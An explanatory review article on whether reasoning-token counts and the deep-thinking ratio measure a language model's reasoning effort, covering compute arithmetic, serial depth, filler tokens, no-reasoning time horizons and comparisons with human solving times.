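# Token counts and deep-thinking tokens as measures of a language model's reasoning effort

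## How a language model reasons and what "effort" can mean

Reasoning models are language models that write intermediate text, sometimes tens of thousands of words of it, before they give an answer. OpenAI's o1 popularised them in 2024, and they are now standard in new model releases. Researchers and users often treat the length of that text as a sign of how hard the model worked. Length is easy to count, and users are billed by it, but a long text may be repetitive. In 2026 a group at Google and the University of Virginia proposed an alternative, the deep-thinking ratio, which ignores length and measures how late each word choice settles inside the model. To judge either measure, we need to know roughly how a model produces text and decide what "effort" should mean.

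### From tokens to text

A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text that are often a word or part of one. Nearly all current models are transformers, a kind of neural network built as a stack of layers. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers. Each layer then updates that list, partly by mixing in information from earlier tokens (the attention step) and partly by processing each position on its own. Each layer's output is called the hidden state, and the next layer takes it as input. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI used heavily in research on deep-thinking tokens, has 36 layers.

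After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by an output matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary, to get a score for each possible next token. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the deep-thinking ratio, writes this as p = softmax(W·h), where h is the hidden state and W is the output matrix. One complete run through the layers is called a forward pass.

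The software then samples a token, which means it picks one at random, with more likely tokens picked more often. It adds that token to the text and runs the model again on the longer sequence. Because the picks are random, the same model can give answers of very different lengths to the same question.

This loop matters for reasoning because, within the stack of a standard transformer, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones and from earlier tokens to later ones. A result that first appears in layer 30 can go back to layer 5 for further work only if the model writes it down as a token, which enters at the bottom on the next pass. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) centres its analysis on this constraint.

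### Reasoning traces and effort settings

The intermediate text is the reasoning trace, also called the chain of thought. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka warns against taking the word "reasoning" literally. In *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, Raschka (2026) uses "reasoning model" to mean just a model that outputs such a trace, working through a task step by step.

The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek published a recipe for training these models along with its R1 model. It uses reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. The model attempts mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program can check, and receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Only the final answer and its format counted towards the reward. This reward was enough for the model to start writing explanations, backtracking and correcting its own mistakes.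 Raschka notes that DeepSeek also tried using the content of the trace as a training signal and found that it did not help. Nothing in this recipe ties the length of a trace to the work a problem needs, so the model writes at whatever length happened to accompany correct answers during training.

Current products give users some control over the length of the reasoning trace through an effort setting. OpenAI's documentation lists seven values, from "none" to "max", but each model supports only some of them, and GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't support "none". Anthropic's *Effort* page lists five levels for Claude Fable 5.2, with "high" as the default, and describes effort as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". Anthropic's setting affects tool calls and the visible reply as well as the trace. Google's *Gemini thinking* guide offers levels from "minimal" to "high", depending on the model.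 For the older Gemini 2.5 models, Google let developers request a specific number of thinking tokens, between 128 and 32,768 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It cautioned that the model might overshoot or undershoot that number.

The companies also say that their models adapt without instruction. According to their documentation, OpenAI's models use fewer tokens on simpler tasks, and Google's Gemini adjusts its reasoning to the complexity of the request by default. An effort setting is therefore a request that shifts the model's behaviour, and experiments have to test how closely the length of the reasoning tracks the actual work under such settings.

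For someone studying these products from outside, the token count may be the only number available about what happened before the answer. OpenAI does not show developers the reasoning tokens, but it reports how many there were, from a few hundred to tens of thousands, and charges for them as output. Google can return a summary of the reasoning trace but bills for the full trace.

### Five meanings of effort

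People who talk about a model's effort may have any of these in mind:

- Total computation: all the arithmetic operations the hardware performs to produce the answer.
- Sequential steps: the length of the longest chain of operations in which each one needs the result of the one before.
- Answer-changing computation: the part of the work without which the answer would have come out differently.
- Response to difficulty: the extra work a model does because a problem is harder.
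- Late revision: how far up the stack of layers the model's prediction of a single token goes on changing.

Two models can reach the same answer with very different numbers of tokens. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) describes two Microsoft models adding the same eight numbers, starting with 45, 78 and 23. Both got the right total, but Phi-4, a conventional model, wrote 272 tokens, while Phi-4-reasoning, a version trained further for reasoning, wrote 4,837.

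The second answer took far more total computation than the first. Each generated token requires a forward pass, and the two models are the same size, so the ratio of computation is at least roughly the ratio of token counts, about 18 to 1.

The number of sequential steps in a calculation can be smaller than the total number of operations. Adding eight numbers always takes seven additions. Phi-4 did them one after another (45 + 78 = 123, then 123 + 23 = 146, and so on), which makes a chain seven additions long. Someone with helpers could add the numbers in four pairs, then add the four results in two pairs, then add the last two, finishing the seven additions in three rounds. A transformer also does much of its work in parallel, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the same tree of pairs when they count depth, so combining n numbers takes log₂ n steps.

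In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) define opaque serial depth as the longest chain of elementary operations a model can carry out between one readable token and the next. They point out that in a standard transformer this depth is proportional to the number of layers. They calculate an upper bound of 4,490 for the smallest model they studied in Google's Gemma 3 family and 11,662 for the largest. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 to the largest model's bound. A chain of dependent steps longer than a model's opaque serial depth has to run through the written trace.

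*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows mathematically that a transformer of fixed depth and fixed numerical precision can solve only a narrow class of problems if it must answer at once. With T reasoning steps, it can solve anything that a circuit of T simple logic gates can solve. The paper also reports large gains in experiments on tasks that are hard to do in parallel, such as repeatedly squaring a number, with the greatest gains for models with few layers. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) found that a reasoning trace adds little if its length grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, but considerably more if it grows in proportion to the input.

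These results concern what a long trace makes possible. A model that writes out the same sum five times produces a long trace whose parts hardly depend on each other. Token count limits how long the chain of dependent steps can be, but the model may have used a much shorter one.

*Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* attributes the extra 4,565 tokens to redundant verification. This is plausible, since Phi-4 reached the same answer without them, but not proven, because Phi-4-reasoning might have failed if someone had stopped it at token 272. The direct test is to interrupt the trace and see what the model would answer at that point. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) sampled answers at positions along the traces of six models. It measured a reference position for each trace and counted the tokens after it as overthinking. On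 average, 64.3% of the thinking tokens came after that position. However, a check that changes nothing in a run where the sum is already correct might correct the answer in a run where the first attempt went wrong. How much of the computation matters can therefore depend on whether one looks at a single attempt or at the average over many.

Both models were given the same eight numbers, so the difference in length comes from the models and not from the difficulty of the problem. To see how a model responds to difficulty, an experimenter would have to give one model easier and harder sums and compare its answers. A long answer alone is poor evidence of a hard question. *Efficient Reasoning Models* (2025) gives an example in which DeepSeek-R1 wrote 619 tokens in response to "What is the answer of 1 plus 2?", where 17 would have been enough. The model counted on imaginary fingers and consulted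 a number line.

Late revision is a property of individual tokens. Some tokens in a worked sum are filler ("let me add these numbers"), while others carry a result, such as the 146 that follows "123 + 23 =". Chen and colleagues apply the output matrix to the hidden states of the middle layers to see what the model would have predicted had it stopped there. Their deep-thinking ratio is the share of tokens whose prediction settles only near the final layer. In one response that they plot layer by layer, words like "and" often settled early, while tokens after a plus or equals sign settled late. The answer, 13, settled in progressively earlier layers after it first appeared. If Phi-4-reasoning behaved the same way, each repeated check of the sum would have raised its token count and lowered its deep-thinking ratio, but one plotted response is not enough to show that this pattern is general.

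### What a measure of effort has to do

Token count and the deep-thinking ratio are both proxies, quantities that researchers can compute and use in place of the one they care about. A valid proxy rises when the target quantity rises and stays the same when the target does. It must also allow the comparison that researchers want to make.

Whether a proxy is valid depends on which of the five quantities it stands for. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025), a set of tests for models that think too much or too little, added irrelevant answer options to multiple-choice questions. Across five of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, the trace grew almost linearly, by about 42 tokens per added option. Length worked as a proxy for total computation, because the models ran extra forward passes to produce those tokens, but it looks like a poor proxy for difficulty, since the underlying question was no harder. Rejecting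 an irrelevant option arguably takes some work, so the extra tokens could reflect difficulty if the term includes the amount of material in the question. Anyone using length this way should state that definition.

Many casual uses of these numbers make unsound comparisons. A measure might work for comparing two attempts by one model at the same question but fail across questions or models. Anthropic tells developers that effort levels are calibrated differently in Claude Sonnet 5.5 than in Claude Sonnet 5, so the same level does not produce the same amount of thinking. Tokens are not a common unit across models either, because a large model does more arithmetic per token than a small one, and a deeper model can fit more sequential steps into each token.

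Some designs also run the same layers several times for a single token, an approach called recurrent depth that Raschka (2026) discusses in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*. It drew attention in September 2026, when The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra uses it. OpenAI researchers responded that they had limited its extent (Fortune, 2026). Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Even a twofold difference in depth would make token counts unreliable for comparing sequential work between models.

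Effort is also different from success. A model can get an easy question right with little work, and it can produce a very long trace on a question beyond its ability and still be wrong. Correctness is easy to check, and Chen and colleagues mainly test a measure of effort by how well it predicts correct answers. This test is useful for picking the best of several answers, but it does not show that the measure tracks effort. In their experiments, the token count with its sign flipped predicted accuracy fairly well, and few people would conclude that a model works harder when it writes less. Better evidence would come from problems where the experimenter knows how much work is necessary and can vary it to see whether the measure changes with it.

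Three statistical tools recur in this research. The Pearson correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two quantities follow a straight line, and it is negative when one falls as the other rises. A partial correlation is the correlation that remains between two quantities, such as length and correctness, after removing what a third, such as problem difficulty, can explain. A linear probe is a simple classifier, little more than a weighted sum, that researchers train on a model's hidden states to test whether they contain certain information, such as whether the answer in progress will be correct. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it.

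## How much computation a reasoning token costs

Token counts measure total computation better than they measure the other four meanings of effort. For an open model, anyone can calculate on paper how much computation a reasoning trace took, using its length and a few of the model's dimensions.

### The arithmetic behind a trace

Nearly all of the computation for a token comes from two sources. The first is the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. To produce a token, the model uses each weight for one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N weights does about 2N operations.

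The other is the attention step. In every layer, each token so far has a key and a value, two lists of d numbers, where d is the model's width (the length of its hidden state). The software stores these lists in what engineers call the KV cache, so that it need not compute them again. For the token at position t, each layer compares a third list, the query, with t keys, which takes about 2·t·d operations. It then adds up t values, each weighted by how well its key matched, which takes about 2·t·d more. Over L layers this gives

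cost of the token at position t ≈ 2N + 4·L·t·d

To get the cost of a whole trace of T tokens, we add this up over all positions. The positions from 1 to T sum to about T²/2, so

cost of T tokens ≈ 2NT + 2·L·d·T²

*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) derives the same leading terms. Some papers, such as *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025), report figures half as large because they count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation. Published figures are comparable only after correcting for this difference.

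Take a model with 8 billion weights, 32 layers and a width of 4,096, which is typical of small open models. Its costs, in trillions of operations, are:

| Tokens | Weights | Attention | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 16 | 0.3 | 16 |
| 10,000 | 160 | 26 | 186 |
| 100,000 | 1,600 | 2,621 | 4,221 |

Going from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens multiplies the arithmetic by about 11. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 multiplies it by about 23, because the attention term grows with the square of the length. The two terms are equal at N/(L·d), about 61,000 tokens for this model. In standard designs that crossover is roughly proportional to the width, so attention becomes the larger term at shorter lengths in small models. *InftyThink* (2025) reports that attention dominated the computation in a model with 7 billion weights, but did so in one with 32 billion only for extremely long traces.

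For a given model and prompt, the number of tokens generated closely reflects the amount of computation, and the two are nearly proportional up to about 10,000 tokens. The model runs all its layers for every token, even when the prediction settles in an early layer.

Even within one model, the computation per token can vary. The position t counts from the start of the prompt, so after a 30,000-token prompt, such as a long pasted document, attention to the prompt alone adds almost 16 billion operations to each new token, nearly doubling its computation. Cutting a trace into separate segments, as *InftyThink* does, reduces the computation. Ten segments of 10,000 tokens would take our example model about 1,860 trillion operations, less than half as many as one continuous trace of 100,000 tokens, if we ignore any text carried over between segments.

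The same amount of arithmetic can also take different amounts of time and money. *Kinetics* (2025) criticises earlier work on the resources reasoning uses for overlooking memory access, a critical bottleneck in current systems. For each new token, the hardware must fetch the weights and the cached keys and values from memory, which can take longer than the calculation. Reading a 1,000-token prompt takes about as much arithmetic as writing 1,000 tokens, but it is much faster because the hardware processes the prompt's tokens in parallel and can reuse each weight it fetches.

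### Why token counts do not compare across models

Many of the largest models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer holds many alternative blocks of weights and sends each token through only a few of them. For these models, N in the formula counts only the active weights, meaning those a given token passes through. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports that DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion weights, with about 37 billion active, and Kimi K2 has a trillion, with about 32 billion active. By the 2N rule, Kimi K2 needs about 64 billion operations per token and DeepSeek V3 about 74 billion, so the larger model uses less computation per token. Both use at least four times as much per token as our 8-billion-weight example.

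In recurrent-depth (or looped) models, counting weights underestimates the computation per token. Raschka describes Nanbeige4.2-3B, which passes each token through its 22 layers twice and so uses about as much computation as a 44-layer model. Ouro-Thinking 2.6B runs its 48 layers four times. Some experimental models vary the number of loops from token to token, so length would be an unreliable measure of their computation even within a single trace.

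Sheffield and colleagues note that modern frontier models use sparse attention, in which each token attends to only some of the earlier ones. The T² term assumes that each token attends to all of them. With sparse attention, the values in the table's attention column would be much smaller, and total computation would stay close to proportional to the number of tokens up to greater lengths.

The amount of text in a token also varies. Each model family has its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, so identical traces from two models could have different token counts. In the experiments by Brauer and colleagues, the "5" in a counting sequence took two tokens while a dot took one.

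Raschka observes that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna uses about 80% more tokens than the larger GPT-5.6 Sol at similar performance. Luna would still do less arithmetic in total if each of its tokens required less than about 56% as much arithmetic as one of Sol's. Without knowing the sizes of both models, we can't tell from the token counts which one computed more.

Outsiders may not have the right token count. A provider can generate several answers in parallel and return only the best. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) calculates the computation for such sampling by multiplying the computation for one sequence by the number of sequences, so if a user sees one of eight equally long answers, that answer accounts for an eighth of the computation. A provider can also show a summary of the reasoning trace, whose length need not follow that of the full trace. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki,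 writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the company has hidden the full trace since o1-preview. For such products, the billed count of reasoning tokens is a better guide than the visible text.

### Steps in sequence

Our example model would use about 163 trillion operations to generate ten separate traces of 1,000 tokens, not far below the 186 trillion for a single trace of 10,000 tokens. But the single trace allows about ten times as many sequential steps, because each token can build on all the ones before it.

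Sheffield and colleagues give an approximate formula for the opaque serial depth of a standard transformer, which is the depth of one forward pass:

depth ≈ L·(4·log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

Here S is the length of the text so far, and each logarithm is rounded up. The logarithms come from adding numbers in pairs, as in the earlier example with eight numbers. For our example model, the depth is 2,400 steps at 1,000 tokens and 2,528 at 10,000, so a text ten times as long makes a single pass only about 5% deeper. The difficulty of the question doesn't affect the depth, because a standard transformer runs the same layers in the same order for every input.

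Each token the model generates becomes input to the next pass, so the depths of the passes add up. Besta and colleagues define the depth of a whole generation as this sum. In our example, it is at most 2.4 million steps for 1,000 tokens and about 25 million for 10,000. Parallel hardware can't shorten this chain of passes, because the model can't start on token 502 until token 501 exists.

Some problems seem to need long chains. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of planning when actions have uncertain results. Under widely believed conjectures, no shallow circuit of reasonable size can solve such problems in general, even if it does many operations in parallel.

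So far, developers have added sequential steps mostly through longer written reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues found that the depth of open models has grown slowly in recent years, with none above 17,000. Meta's COCONUT instead uses latent reasoning, which feeds the model's hidden state back in as the next input without first turning it into a token. Each latent step lengthens the chain of steps without adding to the readable text.

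### Filler tokens

An ordinary reasoning token adds computation through its forward pass, and its text carries a result back to the model's first layer. Researchers separate these two effects by placing filler tokens, meaningless text such as a row of dots or a count from 1 to 100, between the question and the answer. The filler is the same for every question, so its text can't carry any results. It still gives the model extra positions at which to compute, and the answer token can attend to all of them. But information passes through the layers only once between question and answer, so filler adds parallel computation but no further sequential passes.

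Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) showed in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that a transformer can learn to use this extra width. They trained a small model (34 million weights, 4 layers) on 3SUM, a task in which the model must decide whether any three digit sequences in a list of short ones add up to zero in every digit, ignoring carries (so 10 counts as 0). With 12 sequences in the list, the model reached 100% accuracy when dots came before the answer. Models that answered immediately reached 66%, close to chance, even after five times as many passes through the training data.

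The task suits filler tokens because it splits into independent parts. The model can add the first and second sequences at one dot, the first and third at another, and so on. In the next layer, it can check at each dot whether some other sequence completes that dot's pair. At the answer token, it then only has to find a dot with a match.

The model learned this only from a mixture of dots and written solutions, and the written solutions had to list the pair sums in a fixed order that could be computed in parallel. When the written solutions instead adapted each step to the result of the last, as human reasoning does, the models generally failed to use the dots. Training only on examples with dots left accuracy at about 71% on a slightly longer version of the task, no better than answering immediately. Pfau and colleagues also prove that filler can't take a transformer beyond the class of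 problems that constant-depth circuits can solve. Determining whether two points in a network are connected is probably outside that class, but a transformer can do it by writing out enough steps.

Commercial models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did not benefit from filler. But in December 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, then at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reported that filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 45% to 51% on mathematics problems that it had to answer without written reasoning. Repeating the question also helped. As far as is publicly known, nobody had trained the model to benefit from either.

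Changes to the prompt could also explain the improvement. Adding filler usually means adding an instruction that mentions it, changing the worked examples and moving the answer further from the question. Any of these might improve the answers without the model doing any useful computation over the filler.

One way to test this is to vary the amount of filler. If the prompt's wording were responsible for the gain, ten filler tokens should help about as much as five hundred. Brauer and colleagues report that in Greenblatt's tests of commercial models, the gain grew smoothly with the length of the filler. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports the same pattern on competition mathematics. Astra scored 77% without filler. Counting to 10 added 2 percentage points, counting to 100 added 9.5, and counting to 500 added about 12. Every run with filler included the instruction about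 it, so the instruction could explain the first 2 points but hardly the other 10. On another benchmark in the same tests, about strategic scheming with numerical answers, the prompt does seem to have lowered the score, which fell by 14 points when Astra counted to 10 but by only about 4 when it counted to 500.

Brauer and colleagues provide more direct evidence from DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. Their questions included small systems of equations and sums such as "the age at which Mozart died plus 93". Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% on the equations and from 54% to 72% on sums that required recalling one fact, but only from 21% to 24% on sums that required two. Scrambled counting or alphabet sequences helped less than ordered ones. Filler placed before the question did not help, as we would expect if the model computes over the filler, because a token can attend only to what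 precedes it and so these tokens have no access to the question.

They then took pairs of questions with the same number to add but a different fact to recall, and copied the model's cached keys and values at the filler positions from the first question to the second. The answer to the first question rose from 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking of possible answers to the second question, and in 13% of cases the model gave it as its answer. So the filler positions held information about the specific question, and the model used it.

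The same study used the logit lens, which applies the output matrix to the middle layers to read their predictions. When the model solved the equations with filler tokens, the intermediate values appeared across the layers in the same order as when it answered immediately, but spread over more positions. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before it was written. The filler computation thus resembled one ordinary forward pass using more positions, which fits the argument that filler adds width but not depth.

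Still, not every gain from filler comes from work on the question. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models using a count from 1 to 100 as filler. Opus 4.5 rose from 46% to 57% on multi-step arithmetic and from 72% to 82% on multiplying four-digit numbers. DeepSeek V3.2 gained 7 points on multiplication but lost 2 on arithmetic, and GLM-5 lost 3 on multiplication. In more detailed tests on Qwen3-235B, the kinds of filler that lowered multiplication scores most without worked examples raised them most with ten examples. With lists of animals or fruits as filler, Qwen3.5-397B scored close to 0% on multiplication, largely because it stopped giving short answers in the required format.

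Baherwani and colleagues found that, on multiplication without worked examples, Qwen3-235B kept its gain from filler tokens even when those tokens could not attend to the question or anything else before them. This is their hardest result to explain by extra computation, because the filler tokens could not have been working on the particular multiplication. The researchers suggest that the filler may change how attention is distributed or shift positions in a useful way, and they decline to attribute the gains to extra computation alone.

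Smaller models give similarly mixed results. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains of up to 12 points on multiple-choice questions from inserting spaces, line breaks, dots and similar tokens, but more than 64 padding tokens severely hurt performance in all but one of the models tested. I wouldn't treat every gain as hidden reasoning, but the transplant results are hard to explain by wording.

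### Answering with no written reasoning

Filler changes scores by a few points in most models. Recent models can also solve some problems with no reasoning tokens, which is a bigger problem for treating token counts as a measure of effort. Researchers often express this ability as a time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model gets right half the time.

Redwood Research's *Measuring no-CoT math time horizon* estimated a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for Opus 4.5 on mathematics problems, and found that the horizon had been doubling roughly every nine months. It used human times that Opus 4.5 had estimated, rather than measured times. *Think Fast* (Gould, Ward and colleagues, 2026) introduced a much broader set of tests, covering mathematics, puzzles, programming and other subjects. On its short-answer tasks, GPT-5.5 had a horizon of 3 minutes, with a confidence interval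 from under a minute to about an hour.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* applies 37 of these benchmarks to Astra. Astra has no setting that turns reasoning off, so the testers used low effort with a special instruction and checked that all of the roughly 71,000 responses contained no hidden reasoning tokens. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, which made the horizon hard to estimate. A direct fit to the short-answer tasks gave 2.5 hours. Leaving out the benchmarks that Astra had saturated gave about 9 minutes. Adding ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assuming Astra would score zero on all of them, gave 19 minutes. The testers' best guess was 15 to 40 minutes. A commenter objected that nothing in the data justified the assumed zeros and that Astra might not have a well-defined horizon.

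Astra's very uneven abilities without written reasoning give the objection some support. It correctly answered 89% of the questions in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and followed chains of up to ten lookups without an error. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract visual puzzles, it scored 55%, compared with 1% for GPT-5.5. But it solved only 31% of the sudoku puzzles and 15% of the KenKen puzzles, which are number grids with arithmetic constraints. Solving such grids often means trying a number, following its consequences and going back, so they may need more sequential steps than one pass allows, though the tests do not establish that this is why Astra did poorly on them.

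Pachocki reports that better pretraining has made OpenAI's models much smarter even when they don't write out any reasoning. Extra depth is unlikely to explain all of the improvement, since Astra is at most twice as deep as GPT-4. A newer model may have learned to do more within the same number of steps. If so, its trace may be shorter because it does work inside the forward pass that an older model wrote out. It could also use zero reasoning tokens and still solve a problem that would take a person several minutes.

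## Whether longer reasoning tracks harder problems

Token counts are a poor unit for comparing models, but a single model might still write more when a problem is harder. To test this, researchers need a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the model. Some have used the time people take to solve the same problem, and others have used mazes and puzzles whose solutions have a known number of steps.

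### The comparison with human response times

The strongest evidence for length comes from neuroscientists at MIT. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, gave people and DeepSeek-R1 the same problems. They compared how long people took with how many tokens the model wrote before answering. There were seven kinds of problem:

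- sums written in digits
- sums written in words
- syllogisms
- judgements of whether several statements are consistent
- chains of relations (if A is above B and B is above C, is A above C?)
- questions about short everyday scenes
- ARC puzzles, in which pairs of coloured grids show a transformation that the solver must work out and apply to a new grid

MIT News' *The cost of thinking* explains that the team timed people to the millisecond but not the model, because a model's speed depends more on the hardware than on the problem.

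The study compared the number of tokens the model used on each problem with the time people took on it. The correlation averaged 0.57 across problems within a task, and was 0.97 across tasks, where each kind of problem is one data point. Sums took people the least time and the model the fewest tokens, and ARC puzzles took the most of both. Five other open models gave similar results.

A correlation of 0.57 is substantial, but a straight line through the points would account for only about a third of the variation in human times (0.57² ≈ 0.32). The average also hides large differences between tasks, with correlations of 0.43 for syllogisms and 0.27 for relational reasoning. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Wang (2026) reanalysed the published data and found rank correlations on the ARC puzzles of 0.16 to 0.30 for five reasoning models and −0.05 for DeepSeek-V3, a conventional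 model.

The correlation of 0.97 is imprecise because it rests on only seven points. If we treat the seven tasks as a random sample of reasoning tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to just under 1. The tasks also differ in many ways besides difficulty. An ARC puzzle has far more to take in than a sum and a whole grid to fill, so people would spend longer on it even if they saw the rule at once. A model that copies out grids as it works would write more for the same reason. Comparisons within one task avoid most of these differences, so the figure of 0.57 is more informative.

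A positive correlation within a task means that the model tends to write longer traces for problems that take people longer. This is useful to know about a large set of problems, but it is weak evidence about any single trace, and it doesn't explain why human solving time and trace length are related.

### Three letters and their replies

PNAS, the journal that published the study, printed three critical letters in 2026, each with a reply from de Varda's team.

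Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, objected that the study read a correlation as a causal link. They varied the length of GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning trace on six of the seven tasks, from no trace to high effort, and accuracy hardly changed on five of those six. The model also used about as many tokens to add two-digit numbers as one-digit numbers, although people took longer over the two-digit sums. They attribute the correlation to training data in which harder problems come with longer worked solutions. A model could reproduce that pattern without putting extra computation where a problem needs it.

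*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) summarises the replies by de Varda's team to the critical letters, one of which Hu wrote. In reply to Vankov and colleagues, the team argued that traces are linked to accuracy and that their length increases with several known sources of difficulty in arithmetic. They attributed the wordy traces that models produce for sums like 2 + 2 to a floor effect at the easy end of the scale.

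Hu and Wang tested the arithmetic claim with GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B. They compared four pairs of easier and harder problems: addition and subtraction, sums without and with carrying, two numbers and three, and one digit and two. With two formats and two models, this gave 16 comparisons at each of three effort settings. The models used more tokens on the harder problems in 47 of the 48 comparisons. However, the three sets of 16 are nearly repeats of one another, because the problems were the same each time and the effort setting barely changed the token counts, so they provide less evidence than 48 independent comparisons would.

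Carrying slows people down significantly when the sum is in digits but not when it is in words. GPT-OSS-120B wrote significantly more tokens for digit sums that required carrying at all three effort settings, while the smaller model did not show the pattern clearly. A fixed habit of writing long answers would not produce the larger model's result. Vankov and colleagues seem to be right that token counts respond only weakly to the number of digits. For sums in words at high effort, for instance, the difference for GPT-OSS-120B only just reached significance (p = 0.045).

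The accuracy result is a problem for only some uses of token counts. Every reasoning model in the MIT data gets almost all of the sums right, so extra tokens have little room to improve accuracy there. Length can also mark a problem as hard without helping to solve it. If GPT-OSS-120B does nearly as well on five tasks with no trace, then the tokens it writes on those tasks respond to difficulty but do little to change whether the answer is right. Of the five meanings of effort, length would then be a fair proxy for response to difficulty but a bad one for answer-changing computation.

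Hu suggested in a letter that a trace may be "performative scaffolding", text that shapes what the model writes next without recording the computation behind the answer. De Varda and colleagues replied that a trace's length can predict human thinking time even if the trace doesn't accurately reflect the model's computation, and that people's spoken accounts of their own reasoning don't clearly reveal it either. De Varda had already told MIT News that traces often contain errors or nonsense even when the answer is right, and that the real computation probably doesn't take place in language. The reply is sound for token counts, which can track difficulty whatever the words mean, but it also means that the correlation can't be evidence that the written steps are the ones the model needed.

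Dujmović compared a bird with a car to argue that two systems can behave alike without working alike. De Varda and colleagues accepted much of this but defended the correlation as an empirical regularity that needs explaining. They interpreted it as reflecting what a problem demands from any solver rather than the algorithm the solver runs. The dispute matters little for measuring difficulty, because a proxy can work even if the model doesn't resemble a person.

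### What the effort setting changes

Reasoning length is an unreliable measure of difficulty if it tracks difficulty at only one effort setting. Hu and Wang therefore ran their two models at low, medium and high effort on the six tasks other than ARC, and correlated the log of the token count with the log of human response time.

The correlations hardly changed between effort settings, either within or across tasks. Within tasks, they ranged from 0.24 to 0.91 depending on the task and model. Across tasks, they were 0.893 at low effort, 0.887 at medium and 0.892 at high.

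Hu and Wang tested for a difference by calculating Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The factors were between 0.41 and 0.43, so the data are about 2.4 times as likely if effort makes no difference as if it does. By convention, even moderate evidence requires a ratio of 3. With only 12 pairs of correlations in each comparison, the result is inconclusive but leans towards no effect.

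A larger problem is that the effort setting had little effect. On arithmetic, both models wrote practically the same number of tokens at high effort as at low. Hu and Wang say in their methods that an unchanged correlation is uninformative if the setting doesn't change the length. Yet they interpret the lack of change as evidence that the setting caps the length of the trace and that training determines how the model distributes tokens across problems. That may be right, but the problems may also have been too easy for the models to have more to write.

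The same weakness affects part of the experiment by Vankov and colleagues, because comparing accuracy at low and high effort is not very informative if the traces are almost equally long. Their condition with no trace does not have this problem.

Other models respond to the effort setting much more strongly. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* tested how far small changes in the presentation of options sway a model's decisions. In its experiments, the estimated cost of GPT-5's reasoning rose nearly 30-fold from minimal to low effort and more than 100-fold from minimal to medium, without a matching increase in the difficulty of the decisions.

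Such a jump could leave the correlation with human time unchanged. If a setting multiplies the length of every trace by the same factor, it adds the same constant to the logarithm of every length, which doesn't affect the correlation. So even a perfectly stable correlation across effort settings only shows that the order and relative spacing of the problems stay the same. The absolute number of tokens depends on the setting, so someone who doesn't know the setting can't tell whether a trace of 2,000 tokens came from an easy problem at high effort or a hard one at low effort.

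### Other kinds of problem

In several of the original tasks, such as syllogisms, the form of a problem hints at its difficulty. A model could learn which forms are hard and write more for them without searching any harder for the answer. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) avoids such hints by using abductive reasoning, which means choosing the best explanation for incomplete evidence. In one item, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later the performers have to make something seem like part of the act. The two possible explanations are that Alec jumped up in front of everyone and that his phone rang during a performance, and the second is correct. Nothing in the form of the item indicates how hard the choice is.

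Arthur collected answers from 120 people on 160 such items, with each person seeing 40. Longer items took people longer, with a correlation of 0.67, so Arthur used partial correlations to remove the effect of the problem's length. What remained was positive for all seven reasoning models:

| Model | Partial correlation with human time |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.55 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.41 |
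| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.33 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.30 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-32B-Thinking | 0.23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (not a reasoning model) | 0.20 |

Human times are noisy, and Arthur estimates that the best model explains about 35% of the variation that any predictor could explain. Models and people also tended to fail on the same items. People were right on 82.5% of the items that DeepSeek-R1 answered correctly but only 47.8% of those it got wrong, which is slightly worse than guessing.

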